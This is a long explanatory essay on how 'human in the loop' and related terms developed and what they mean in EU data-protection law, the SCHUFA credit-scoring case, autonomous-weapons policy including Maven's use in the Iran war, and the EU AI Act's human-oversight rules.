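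In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal classed several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions, according to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024). They included assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber had said that employees on a risk team in Kraków reviewed the suspected fraud cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges weren't persuaded that the employees' role was much more than symbolic.

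### When lawyers began to speak of a loop

The French act, the directive and Article 22 do not use the phrase "human in the loop". The 2018 guidelines refer to "human involvement" and "human intervention". An early example of the newer wording is the title of Meg Leta Jones's *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), a history of how Europe and the United States regulated automated decisions. Jones connects the European right with the dignity of the person whose data the computer processes. By her account, US policy favoured full automation because people saw computers as fair and objective.

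France wrote its rule on decisions made solely by machine in 1978, for reasons that had little to do with training a model, so the legal idea did not come from computer science. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending in Germany, gives the more common account, that "human in the loop" first described ways to improve a model's accuracy and that both the idea and the label later entered law. The label may have reached some lawyers that way, but it already had other meanings when it was applied to the older legal requirement.

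### The SCHUFA judgment

German lending often divides running the program and making the decision between two companies, while the usual picture of Article 22 has one company doing both. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay and sends it to a bank, which then decides whether to lend.

An applicant known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described the method in general terms, but withheld the details, including the weight of each item, as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained unsuccessfully to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse, then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to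 the Court of Justice of the EU. Biber describes it as the first Article 22 case to come before the Court of Justice.

In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already accepted SCHUFA's argument that a credit score is preparation for somebody else's decision. If that was right, SCHUFA made no decision, and the bank might avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal.

The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges considered the three parts of Article 22. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and they classed SCHUFA's calculation as automated profiling. They found that the score had a significant effect because, according to the Wiesbaden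 court, an applicant with too low a score would almost always be refused a bank loan.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's final act counted as the decision. The bank usually couldn't explain the score, because SCHUFA hadn't told it how the calculation worked. SCHUFA would have no duty to give the extra information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, so OQ would be unable to get it from either company. Treating the score as the decision placed the duties on SCHUFA, which had the information.

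The judgment also settled whether Article 22 applies only when a person invokes it, as some lawyers had argued because it is phrased as a right. The Court called it a prohibition in principle, as the regulators had in 2018, so a company must comply whether or not anyone objects. The judges didn't decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law, and left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether a German statute on scoring provided a valid exception.

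Züger and colleagues read the judgment to mean that a decision is still solely automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. That is the position in the 2018 guidelines, and the judgment supports their purpose, but the Court's ruling was narrower. The Court treated the score itself as the decision. Because no human was involved in producing the score, the Court didn't have to settle how much work a bank employee must do for a decision not to count as solely automated.

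In a later case, an Austrian mobile-phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that showed how the check had used their data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Without such an explanation, someone who asks a loan officer to reconsider may not know what to contest.

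### Binns and Veale on decisions with several stages

Two years before the SCHUFA judgment, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argued in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that Article 22 was badly suited to decisions made in stages. The paper describes five complications, which a bank with a traffic-light system can illustrate.

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications. Its program gives 600 a green light, 250 a red light and 150 a yellow light, where yellow means it can't make a clear recommendation. Experienced analysts study the yellow cases and approve 90. Employees confirm the green and red results without opening the files, so nobody has considered the circumstances of the 250 people with a red light. The bank can truthfully say that experts decide the difficult cases, and its overall level of human input may look adequate even though it automates the decision for some applicants.

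A second difficulty is identifying which step counts as the decision. It could be the credit score, the red light or the letter that the employee sends. Whether a human took part depends on which step is chosen, and perhaps so does which company is responsible.

Binns and Veale also ask whether the effects that count are those the program could have had on an applicant or only those it did have. The program refuses some applicants and sends others to an analyst. If possible effects count, every applicant has been through a significant automated process. If only actual effects count, those sent to an analyst may have no claim, though they went through the same program.

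Early stages can limit what a later reviewer can do. If an employer's program picks 20 candidates out of 2,000, the manager who interviews them makes a genuine choice, but only among those 20. Focusing on the last step can also distract from earlier choices, such as where to set the cut-off for a red light.

SCHUFA partly answers the second objection and the last two. A court can now treat a score produced early in the process as the decision if a low score practically rules out a loan, so a credit agency can't rely on the involvement of an employee elsewhere who does little more than pass on the result.

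The legal status of SCHUFA's scoring depends on how its customers use the scores, and it remains unclear how strongly a bank must draw on a score for the scoring to count as an automated decision. OQ's case was easier because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If a second bank used the same score as one of ten factors and often lent to people with low scores, SCHUFA might not have made an automated decision about that bank's applicants, even though its calculation was the same.

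The judgment also leaves the applicant dealing with two companies, because only an employee at SCHUFA can correct the score and only the bank can grant the loan. It doesn't settle how to treat a process that automates decisions for only some people, or whether effects that never happened should count.

### What reviewers do in German consumer lending

Züger and colleagues studied how banks arrange this work. They held a discussion with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included people from the German financial regulator, SCHUFA and debt-advice services. The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million.

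The banks' systems used a traffic light. A green light meant the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and a red light meant she should refuse it. A yellow light sent the case to a risk analyst, who could consider other information and decide largely independently of the program. According to the interviewees, the programs followed rules set by management and didn't use machine learning, though some staff who worked with them called them AI.

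The yellow light routes cases by confidence and, like CrowdFlower's routing, misses the program's confident mistakes. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover those ten months, but the program classed him as having no income and would always refuse him. An employee who understood his situation had to overrule it.

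In another case, an adviser didn't think a home loan for parents on parental leave was possible until an employee suggested doing everything by hand. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and regard it as a separate role, because the employee recognised that the form had no place for a relevant fact rather than finding an error in the calculation. Online applications make this harder, because the applicant enters the data alone and may have no way to explain anything unusual.

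Human involvement didn't always help the applicant. One adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department had turned down a sound customer because another business in the same sector had once defaulted. A researcher had heard a lender's representative say that an employee's bad gut feeling could stop a loan even when everything else looked good. Article 22 doesn't protect applicants from either kind of refusal, because a person really did make the decision.

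The study also identifies pressures that don't appear in a job description. An employee whose bonus depends on the amount lent may be more willing to approve a loan than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Someone who fears punishment for a mistake may be less willing to reject the system's recommendation, because following it is easier to defend. Employees who misunderstand the system can't easily judge when to distrust it, which matters because regulators require competence.

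These interviews are good evidence that ways around the program exist, but they don't show how often anyone uses them, because the researchers didn't watch employees make decisions or count how many recommendations they changed. One credit-risk manager insisted that "people make the decisions", but managers have a legal reason to say this, especially since SCHUFA. His statement is also hard to reconcile with the Wiesbaden court's finding about low scores. Both could be true if analysts use their discretion mainly on yellow cases and advisers seldom question a red light, but testing that would require the banks' records.

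### Newer definitions in Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act names no other factor, but a government minister can specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026.

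The definition is close to the one in the EU regulators' guidance, but its consequences are different. A British company can now make most significant decisions by machine without relying on one of Article 22's three exceptions. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. For an ordinary loan, the law therefore requires human involvement mainly after a refusal, when the applicant asks for it.

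California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test for human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

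| Rules | What the person must do | What follows if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2018 | Have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all relevant data and actually influence the result | Article 22 prohibits the decision unless an exception applies |
| UK Act, 2025 | Be meaningfully involved, taking account of the extent of profiling | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards |
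| California rules | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision | The business must give notice, explain the decision on request and usually let people opt out |

The Californian rules apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. In some cases a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out, for example if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for these decisions. Many bank loans will be exempt because the state's privacy act excludes personal data covered by a federal law on financial privacy.

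An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that a person used as a key factor in a decision, but the regulator dropped this in 2025. The Californian test depends on how the reviewer works, while the SCHUFA test depends on how much the score determines the result. If a diligent reviewer gives great weight to a score and nearly always agrees with it, her decisions can fall outside the Californian rules, but under SCHUFA the credit agency's scoring could still count as automated decision-making.

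None of the three tests requires the reviewer to be more accurate than the program, so a bank could pass all of them with a reviewer who made its decisions worse. Leaving accuracy out makes the tests easier to apply, because a regulator can check an employee's training, powers and access to the file without knowing which applicants would have repaid.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the article would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The exceptions would stay much the same, but the new wording could weaken the argument that automated decisions are prohibited unless a company can justify them.

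The other change would broaden what counts as "necessary" under the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company can't rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. The guidelines say that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need a program to draw up a shortlist. A bank with enough loan officers would find necessity harder to prove. Under the proposal, the bank could use the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

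That would matter a good deal in consumer lending. If a bank refuses 10,000 applications a year and one refused applicant in fifty asks for human intervention, its employees have to review 200 cases. The other 9,800 people have the same right but don't use it, perhaps because they don't know about it or don't expect it to help.

Member states resisted at least the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note to delegations, described a text that kept the prohibition with limited exemptions. That text also kept the Commission's reading of "necessary" but explained it in a recital. The Council's 22 June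 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), still included that explanation and the right to obtain human intervention.

National governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A draft report published in June by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and Parliament still had no position in late October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Article 22 therefore remains in force as adopted in 2016, and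 the SCHUFA judgment is the main authority on what counts as a decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, which separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, doesn't replace it.

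## In, on and out of the loop in the debate on autonomous weapons

Military research on gunners and pilots dated back to the Second World War, and military planners were still talking about loops when they began to buy drones. Before 2012 the US Air Force predicted that humans would "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", meaning that they would monitor some decisions instead of making them. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, quoted that prediction and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

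The phrase therefore seems to have reached weapons policy from military engineering, without passing through machine learning. This inference rests on a shared setting and vocabulary, not on a document that records the borrowing. The loop had also changed, from a gunner continuously correcting his aim to what *Losing Humanity* calls a "decision-making loop", in which the person may make only a single decision to fire.

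### Three positions for one air-defence operator

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by what a person does:

- With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and use force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, the robot can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, the robot does both without any human input or interaction.

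Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, credited the report with separating concerns about autonomous weapons from those about drones. The drones of 2012 had a human in the loop, because a person decided whether to fire.

Suppose a gun protects a military base from rockets. A rocket flying at 300 metres a second appears on the radar 3 kilometres away, so it will land in ten seconds. The computer takes two seconds to identify it, and the gun must open fire at least four seconds before impact. That leaves the operator four seconds. The computer sometimes mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat, so the outcome depends on her position:

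| Operator's position | What makes the gun fire | If she does nothing about a rocket | If she does nothing about a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | She presses "fire" | The rocket lands | The aircraft is safe |
| On the loop | Four seconds pass and she hasn't pressed "stop" | The gun fires at the rocket | The gun fires at the aircraft |
| Out of the loop | The computer identifies a target | The gun fires, and she has no button | The gun fires, and she has no button |

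If eight rockets arrive together, she has half a second for each. The writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, gives the same figure for overriding C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. He adds that few operators are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement. The report therefore treats a human on the loop as out of the loop, and the weapon as fully autonomous, if the supervision is too limited to stop an attack.

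Real systems are harder to place than the table suggests. A US Army publication described a human operator certifying C-RAM's targets, which would put the operator in the loop, but Singer thought the operator had only a veto. Germany's Mantis gun could fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about 3 kilometres away, and Human Rights Watch couldn't establish whether the operator monitoring it could override it. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode, so whether its operator was in the loop would depend on the mode selected.

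### Authorisation and responsibility

Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The human operator is there to make these judgements and answer for them. Robohub's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a commentary on the report, noted that a human operator authorised every robot strike at the time, so each decision to kill could be traced to a person.

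Human Rights Watch argued that full autonomy would make it hard to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful attack. The robot could not be punished, and holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable would be difficult and arguably unfair.

This operator has a different job from the radiologist who labels scans. When the operator refuses a target, she prevents one attack. Engineers might record her refusal and retrain the software on it, but she has done her job even if they don't. Someone who labels thousands of images for the same software may make it far more accurate without authorising any attack.

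*Losing Humanity* also argues that a robot couldn't tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that it would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing. Defenders of autonomous weapons replied that a robot wouldn't kill out of fear or anger either. Part of this dispute depends on how good the machines are, and they have improved a great deal since 2012. The argument about responsibility would still apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

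People in the loop do make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Little or no AI was involved, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, as O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Responsibility could at least be traced, though the US military disciplined nobody.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

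Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The word "loop" appears neither there nor in the Department of Defense's 2023 revision. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Their categories nevertheless resemble the three positions:

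| Category in the directive | What the operator does | Nearest loop phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or the specific group that the weapon attacks | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous ("human-supervised" in 2012) | Can intervene and end an attack | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Out of the loop |

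The loop terms don't match the directive's categories exactly. If an operator picks out a formation of enemy tanks and launches a homing missile at it, the directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back and no person is in the loop after launch.

The directive doesn't ban any of these categories. Supervised weapons are allowed to defend bases and ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2012 version ruled out human targets for this use, and the 2023 version limits the targets to equipment and other materiel. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. With those approvals, or a waiver for urgent military need, the US can field a weapon with nobody in or on the loop.

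The US government explained its wording in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement varies between weapons, situations and the functions of a single weapon. A computer may perform some of those functions better than a person. The aim was for the weapon to carry out its commander's intention, which doesn't always require somebody to approve each shot. A strict rule requiring a human in the loop would have ruled out the automatic use of Phalanx, a gun for shooting down incoming missiles that the US Navy first fitted to a ship in 1980.

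A captain who checks that no friendly aircraft are nearby before switching such a gun to automatic has made a serious judgement about the use of force. The three positions describe only what happens afterwards, so she would count as on or out of the loop.

But a flexible standard is hard to violate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision was a missed chance to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. An official quoted by the Department of Defense described the update as "a clarification, not a major change".

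### Meaningful human control

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons and civilian harm, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It wanted a different term from "in the loop" because a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her to is in the loop but controls very little.

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to his later commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). In a 2015 primer, he and the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested that meaningful control would involve operators making informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. The operators would know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers would have tested the weapon, and operators would have trained with it, so that the operators can control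 it effectively.

The operator with four seconds per rocket may not have time to learn enough to meet the second condition, but she could still meet it if she already knew that the airspace was clear. Both this standard and the European regulators' test for meaningful involvement in a loan decision depend on what the person knows and can do, so a signature isn't enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross instead defines an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions": it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments can apply this definition without agreeing on where a loop begins and ends. In 2021 the committee recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the others, for example by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the length of use.

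One objection to the debate on autonomous weapons is that it leaves out the people who build and train software that recommends targets. Suppose a program searches satellite images and suggests buildings to bomb. If an officer chooses one and orders the strike, the program isn't an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, and Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. Yet the program influences which buildings the officer considers, and its suggestions depend partly on the labels used to train it.

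In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had used workers hired through Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower) to label images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. These workers were humans in the loop in the training sense. A labeller's mistake could in principle contribute to a wrong recommendation years later, but labellers do not select or attack targets.

The ethical principles in the 2023 directive make defence staff responsible for the "development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities", which partly answers the objection for weapons. They are a weaker answer for outside contractors or for software that only makes recommendations. The Red Cross has warned separately about such software, but its proposed ban and restrictions concern weapons. The narrower scope is defensible on practical grounds, because a treaty covering every program that helps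 to choose a target would be even harder to negotiate.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary. The commentary adds that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, in the war that the US and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

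O'Connor reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers work at once and planners can prepare targets in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review, which makes meaningful human control increasingly hard to ensure.

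One of the places hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, an unnamed official said in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its full investigation, so the public accounts of the cause come from press reports:

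- Pentagon investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven had contributed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*.
- Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.
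- An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Other sources said the military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Former officials cited by O'Connor put less blame on the software. They thought that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

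Even if all these accounts are right, there may still have been a human in the loop. An officer may have given a valid order based on information that was years out of date. Having a human in the loop in this sense means that someone authorised the strike, but the children's safety depended on whether anybody had checked what the building was now used for.

The reported causes also call for different remedies. Officers needed more time and more reason to doubt Maven if they trusted it too much, but more trust in its warnings, or those of a connected system, if they dismissed them. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, later tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

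Better verification is meant to improve accuracy, but there is little evidence of how accurate Maven is. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the system used in Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it, though the increase alone doesn't prove that the AI was the cause.

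Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. In control engineering terms, if nobody measures the effect of a strike, there is no feedback, and the next decision can repeat the same mistake.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since May 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon and has 128 member countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

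Before a conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. On 21 November, the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) holds Russia responsible for the failure to open formal negotiations.

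Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what a future agreement would mean for algorithmic warfare. If the agreement covers only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, it won't apply to Maven as long as an officer chooses the target and gives the order.

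## From the European ethics guidelines of 2019 to Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union used the term "human in the loop" in its 2019 guidance on AI but not in its 2024 law, the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act instead requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, such as programs that assess credit or sort job applications.

The guidance came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and campaign groups. The group's guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission built on them in a White Paper (a discussion document on possible legislation) and then in its proposal for the AI Act.

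| Document | Loop phrases | How it describes people's role |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines, December 2018 | None | "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" |
| Final guidelines, April 2019 | In the loop, on the loop (and "in command") | Three ways to achieve oversight |
| White Paper, February 2020 | None in its passage on oversight | Four forms of oversight, each with an example |
| Proposal for the Act, April 2021 | None in Article 14 | People can "effectively" oversee the system in use |
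| AI Act, 2024 | None in Article 14 | The same, with changes of detail |

### Three terms in the 2019 guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) already contained much of the substance. The draft said that people who use an AI system at work should be free to depart from its recommendation, and that developers should ask whether they had planned a "stop button". If something went wrong, the system could, as one fall-back, wait for a human operator before continuing.

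The loop phrases arrived in the final version on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a page introducing them, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. A footnote in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which endorsed the guidelines the same day, defines them:

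- With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in "every decision cycle of the system". The footnote adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it in operation.
- With a human in command, people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all, or keep the power to override its decisions.

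At a bank that uses a program to recommend loan decisions, the loan officer who approves or overturns every recommendation is in the loop. A manager who helped set the cut-off score and now watches the refusal rate is on the loop. The directors who decide whether to use the program for home loans are in command. The caveat about keeping a person in the loop is easy to accept for a spam filter, since a person who checked every email would not need the filter.

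These definitions don't match the ones used for weapons. Human Rights Watch's operator on the loop could override a particular attack, but the 2019 definition of "on the loop" refers to intervening in the design, and the power to override a decision falls under "in command". Read literally, the 2019 definition of "on the loop" might even cover the radiologist, because someone who corrects training labels intervenes while the system is being designed. That reading is probably unintended, since the guidelines cover data quality and records of labelling under two other headings.

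The final version also changed when more testing and stricter governance are needed. The draft called for them as a system's autonomy increased, while the final version calls for them as people's ability to oversee the system decreases. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, take this to mean that intensive testing can make up for weak human supervision. On that view, human oversight is one of several safeguards, and a developer can sometimes replace it with another.

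### From the White Paper to the Act

Feedback on the guidelines gave the Commission a reason to legislate. According to the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), existing laws in many sectors didn't specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The White Paper proposed making oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Instead of the three terms, the European Commission gave four examples of what oversight might involve:

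| Form of oversight | Example | Nearest term from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve the output before it takes effect | Refusing social security benefits | In the loop |
| The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards | Refusing a credit card | In command, through the power to override |
| A person monitors the system and can stop it in real time | Stopping a driverless car | On the loop, in the weapons sense |
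| The designers build in limits | A car that stops when visibility is poor | On the loop, in the 2019 sense |

The examples are clearer than the terms they replaced. They distinguish approval before a decision takes effect from review afterwards, which matters to somebody who needs the benefit this month. The last example stretches the idea of oversight, though, because nobody has to be watching when the car stops.

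The phrase stayed in use for a time. In its final checklist, published in July 2020, the expert group still asked developers which of the three 2019 arrangements applied to their system. In an opinion quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the European Parliament warned that a human-in-the-loop approach "is not feasible in all cases" as a way to correct errors. It said people might trust the machine more than their own judgement, and would miss chances to practise their skills. Bainbridge had made the point about skills in 1983.

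No record found so far explains why the Commission dropped the phrase from its legislative documents. A possible reason, suggested by the 2019 definition, is that a legal duty to intervene in every decision cycle would have ruled out driverless cars and much else. Article 14 still kept parts of the definitions. "In command" had included deciding how to use a system "in any particular situation", and Article 14 uses the same words in its clause on the power not to use a system or to override it. The next clause includes the stop button, which goes back to the 2018 draft.

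The French act of 1978, the 1995 directive, Article 22 of the GDPR, Britain's 2025 Act and California's rules also omit the phrase "human in the loop" from their provisions on human involvement. This is a small sample, and a binding law somewhere may well use the phrase, but none of the main European laws on automated decisions depends on it.

### Who carried the term into AI policy

Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, openly borrowed the phrase "human in the loop" from engineering and machine learning for use in regulation. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), first published as a blog post in August 2016, begins with Sheridan's work on supervisory control, then discusses workers who label training data and people who mark emails as spam. Rahwan argues that a human in the loop can make a system accurate and can also be "a powerful tool for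 regulating the behavior of AI systems".

He gives the person two jobs. The first is to notice and correct mistakes. If a credit program rejects an adult because somebody mistyped her age, an employee may spot the error from her photograph. The second is to be accountable, so that somebody bears the consequences of a mistake and has a reason to prevent it. A drone operator could do this second job within seconds, and the programmers of a driverless car might do it over years of development.

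Rahwan's paper is good evidence that some people carried the phrase from machine learning into policy, as the common account says. But he was connecting uses that already existed. He also names control engineering as a source, and writes that many scholars were already calling for human operators to oversee "killer robots" and credit scores.

Rahwan's main argument was that a human in the loop isn't enough. A pilot who oversees an autopilot serves a goal that everybody on board shares. But the software in millions of driverless cars has to balance the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians, and no single operator is entitled to settle that for everyone. Rahwan wanted the public to help decide such trade-offs and check that the systems respect them. He summarised this as "human in the loop" plus a social contract. He and his colleagues had collected more than 30 million answers to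 a survey about dilemmas for driverless cars. The same objection applies to the loan officer, who can reverse one applicant's refusal but doesn't decide how many good customers the bank is willing to refuse to avoid one default.

Singapore was among the first governments to use the phrase in general guidance on AI. Its data-protection commission published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* in January 2019, with three degrees of human involvement:

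- In the loop, the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts on them. A doctor might use it to suggest diagnoses.
- Over the loop, a person can adjust the system while it runs, as a driver can change the route on a navigation system.
- Out of the loop, the system acts with no option for a person to override it, as when an online shop recommends products.

Companies were to choose between them based on how likely the decision was to harm somebody and how serious the harm would be. In the framework, "human in the loop" has exactly the decision sense.

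The European experts added their own loop terms between December 2018 and April 2019. It is unclear whether they copied Singapore. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), an account by the group's coordinator, mentions Singapore among the countries developing AI principles, but the two sets of terms share only "in the loop", which they define differently. During those months the group also received more than 500 comments on its draft and met representatives of the member states, so the terms could have come from many people.

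The weapons debate is a more likely source for "in" and "on", though the evidence is indirect. The 2018 draft warned that autonomous weapons could operate without "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. "Meaningful human control" and "critical functions" both come from that debate, so the experts knew its vocabulary before they adopted any loop terms. Smuha adds that the experts' first theoretical input was a statement by the Commission's ethics advisers, who had taken up the idea of meaningful human control.

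"Human in command" has a clearer history. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups in the EU, called for a "human-in-command approach" to AI in a May 2017 opinion. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, later joined the expert group. The only evidence that the group took the phrase from the committee is that both used it and Muller belonged to both, since no document found so far records the decision to adopt it.

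### Article 14 clause by clause

Suppose a software company sells a bank a program that recommends granting or refusing loans. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the program must comply with the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text. Its five paragraphs work as follows:

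1. The provider must design the program so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use.
2. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.
3. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the program, specify them for the bank to carry out, or do both.
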